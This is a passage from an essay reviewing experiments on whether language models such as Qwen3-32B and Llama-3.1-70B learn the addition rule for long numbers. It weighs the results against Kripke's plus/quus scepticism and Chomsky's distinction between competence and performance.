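The inference is sound but limited, because the probe covered only numbers of up to three digits and the collapse happened beyond 15 digits. The last digit may not have been readable at all in the sums that failed. The probe also missed a good deal, since the plain model got 94% of sums in its trained range right and so must have computed their last digits somewhere. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the number and whether it can apply the procedure, and that their probes don't fully separate the two.

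### Models that receive the rule

In their most direct test, Barman and colleagues put the column rule in the prompt in recursive form. Each step writes one digit at the front of the answer, updates the carry and removes the last digit of each number. The model had to record every step in a fixed format and then give the sum. The test used 100 problems at each length, and the Qwen3 models had their separate reasoning mode switched off.

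With the rule, Qwen3-32B got 90% of the 5-digit sums right and 39% of the 35-digit ones, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. The rule helped Qwen3-32B with long numbers. Without it, the model got 26% of the 35-digit sums right when asked for the answer alone and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way.

But Qwen3-32B seldom reached its correct answers by following the rule. Only 24 of its 90 correct 5-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. According to one sentence in the paper's appendix, no execution was correct even under more lenient marking. This conflicts with the figure of 24, but most of the records were wrong in either case. Across all lengths up to 50 digits, the model removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but its new carry was correct in only 49.4%, about the same as if it had always written one value. For 55,900 + 40,560, it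 wrote 0 for every digit of the answer in its steps and ended with a record that represented 100,000, but then gave the correct sum, 96,460.

The paper's other experiments also separate knowing a rule from applying it:

- In 214 pairs of word problems, the model wrote a formula for one problem and applied it to the other. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas. It applied 181 of them correctly to ordinary quantities but only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits.
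- In 500 yes-or-no geometry problems with the criterion supplied, OLMo-2-32B got 57.4% of the answers right but gave a sound derivation in only 17.6% of cases. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 66.2% and 64.8%.
- Llama-3.1-70B had to say whether every number in a list was positive. Telling it to scan the list for a counterexample helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Small transformers that trained on written steps for this task kept going for longer than those that trained on answers alone, and then collapsed too.

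Qwen3-32B's weakness on the word problems was mostly in the calculation. It scored 43.5% on 13-digit quantities when it had to use its formula, and 45.3% on the same quantities when it did not.

### What the failures establish

The supplied-rule test shows that Qwen3-32B usually didn't reach its answers by the steps it wrote. It doesn't show that the model lacks a general method for adding, because the process that produced 96,460 isn't in the record. The required format may explain some of the failures, since a record counted as wrong if it dropped a leading zero or continued past the last step, and the model continued too far in 941 of 1,000 responses. But the format can't explain the wrong carries, because each carry was a single 0 or 1 that the model could find by adding two digits and the previous carry.

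The scores also don't show what the best models of 2026 can do. The largest Qwen model in the test has 32 billion parameters and ran without its reasoning mode. In Kreitner and colleagues' comparison, reasoning mode made a large difference to another Qwen3 model.

Kripke's plus/quus problem does not predict failure on longer inputs, although Barman and colleagues write that a model which has learned only local regularities will collapse on them "as the plus/quus problem predicts". Jones answers 125, as everybody does, and the sceptic argues that even a lifetime of correct answers would leave open what she meant. A model that fails at 21 digits illustrates the much more familiar point that a learner can fit its examples without having found the intended rule.

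The argument is also hard to test. Barman and colleagues say that better position labels, tools or training on written steps might extend the range further, and that this would be consistent with their view because these methods add structure beyond finite use. So they can count a network's failure as support for the view and attribute its success to the added structure. But every network has some inductive bias, so no network learns from finite use alone. The claim that use alone can't determine a rule therefore depends on the philosophical argument, and the experiments provide little evidence for or against it.

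### Competence and performance

People make mistakes on 50-digit sums too, and nobody concludes that they can't add. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does with that ability on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails through anxiety. It argues that researchers who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to explain away successes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a matching double standard, in which people ignore human slips but expect near-perfect accuracy from a network before crediting it with the same ability.

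*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, tokenisation, context length and output limits as factors that could hide a model's competence, and all of them could plausibly cause errors in long sums. But if every failure can be blamed on such factors, no failure can count against the claim that a model is competent. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat both success and failure as evidence that further findings can overturn, and recommend controlled experiments and causal studies of a model's internals to decide between explanations.

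A model's pattern of errors in addition can help show whether it learned the rule. A person who knows the method makes more mistakes on longer sums, but the mistakes are scattered, and working on paper reduces them. The best model of Zhou, Alon and colleagues made scattered errors of roughly this kind at 100 digits. Shintani's small model failed almost completely when familiar numbers had an extra zero in front, a change that wouldn't affect a person who could add. The decimal models of Price and colleagues consistently failed on carries beyond a certain length, and these failures can't be explained by tiredness or distraction, as a person's might be.

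Researchers can also remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the failure goes away. GPT-5's much higher score with written reasoning suggests that many of its failures came from having to answer immediately. The failures in Qwen3-32B's records are harder to explain this way, because the prompt had already broken the work into single columns. Still, those records show how well the model follows a written procedure with its reasoning mode off, and are only indirect evidence of how well it can add.

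### If one rejects Kripke's scepticism

Many philosophers think that there is a fact about which rule Jones follows. If they are right, most of Barman and colleagues' practical advice is still good, because it depends only on the fact that many procedures fit the same finite set of answers. Price and colleagues' best model carried correctly through about a hundred digits and then became unreliable, so success at one length doesn't guarantee success at every length. Right answers also don't show which method produced them. Of the 90 correct sums, 24 had correct records, which is a good reason to mark the steps separately from the answer.

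Longer tests can still add evidence that a network has learned a rule. Barman and colleagues describe success on unseen cases of a particular rule as mastery of "another finite extension of uses", but anyone who accepts ordinary induction can give that success more weight. Cho and colleagues' models train on 30-digit sums and add 200-digit numbers. A carry rule that works well beyond the trained range explains this far better than a rule that happens to stop just past the last test. Tests with long carry chains, or an account of the network's internals that predicts its errors, would strengthen that explanation.

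Kripke's sceptical argument applies to anything finite that adds, including people. If it shows that no test could reveal that a network means plus, it shows the same about a person, so accepting it wouldn't put networks at a special disadvantage.
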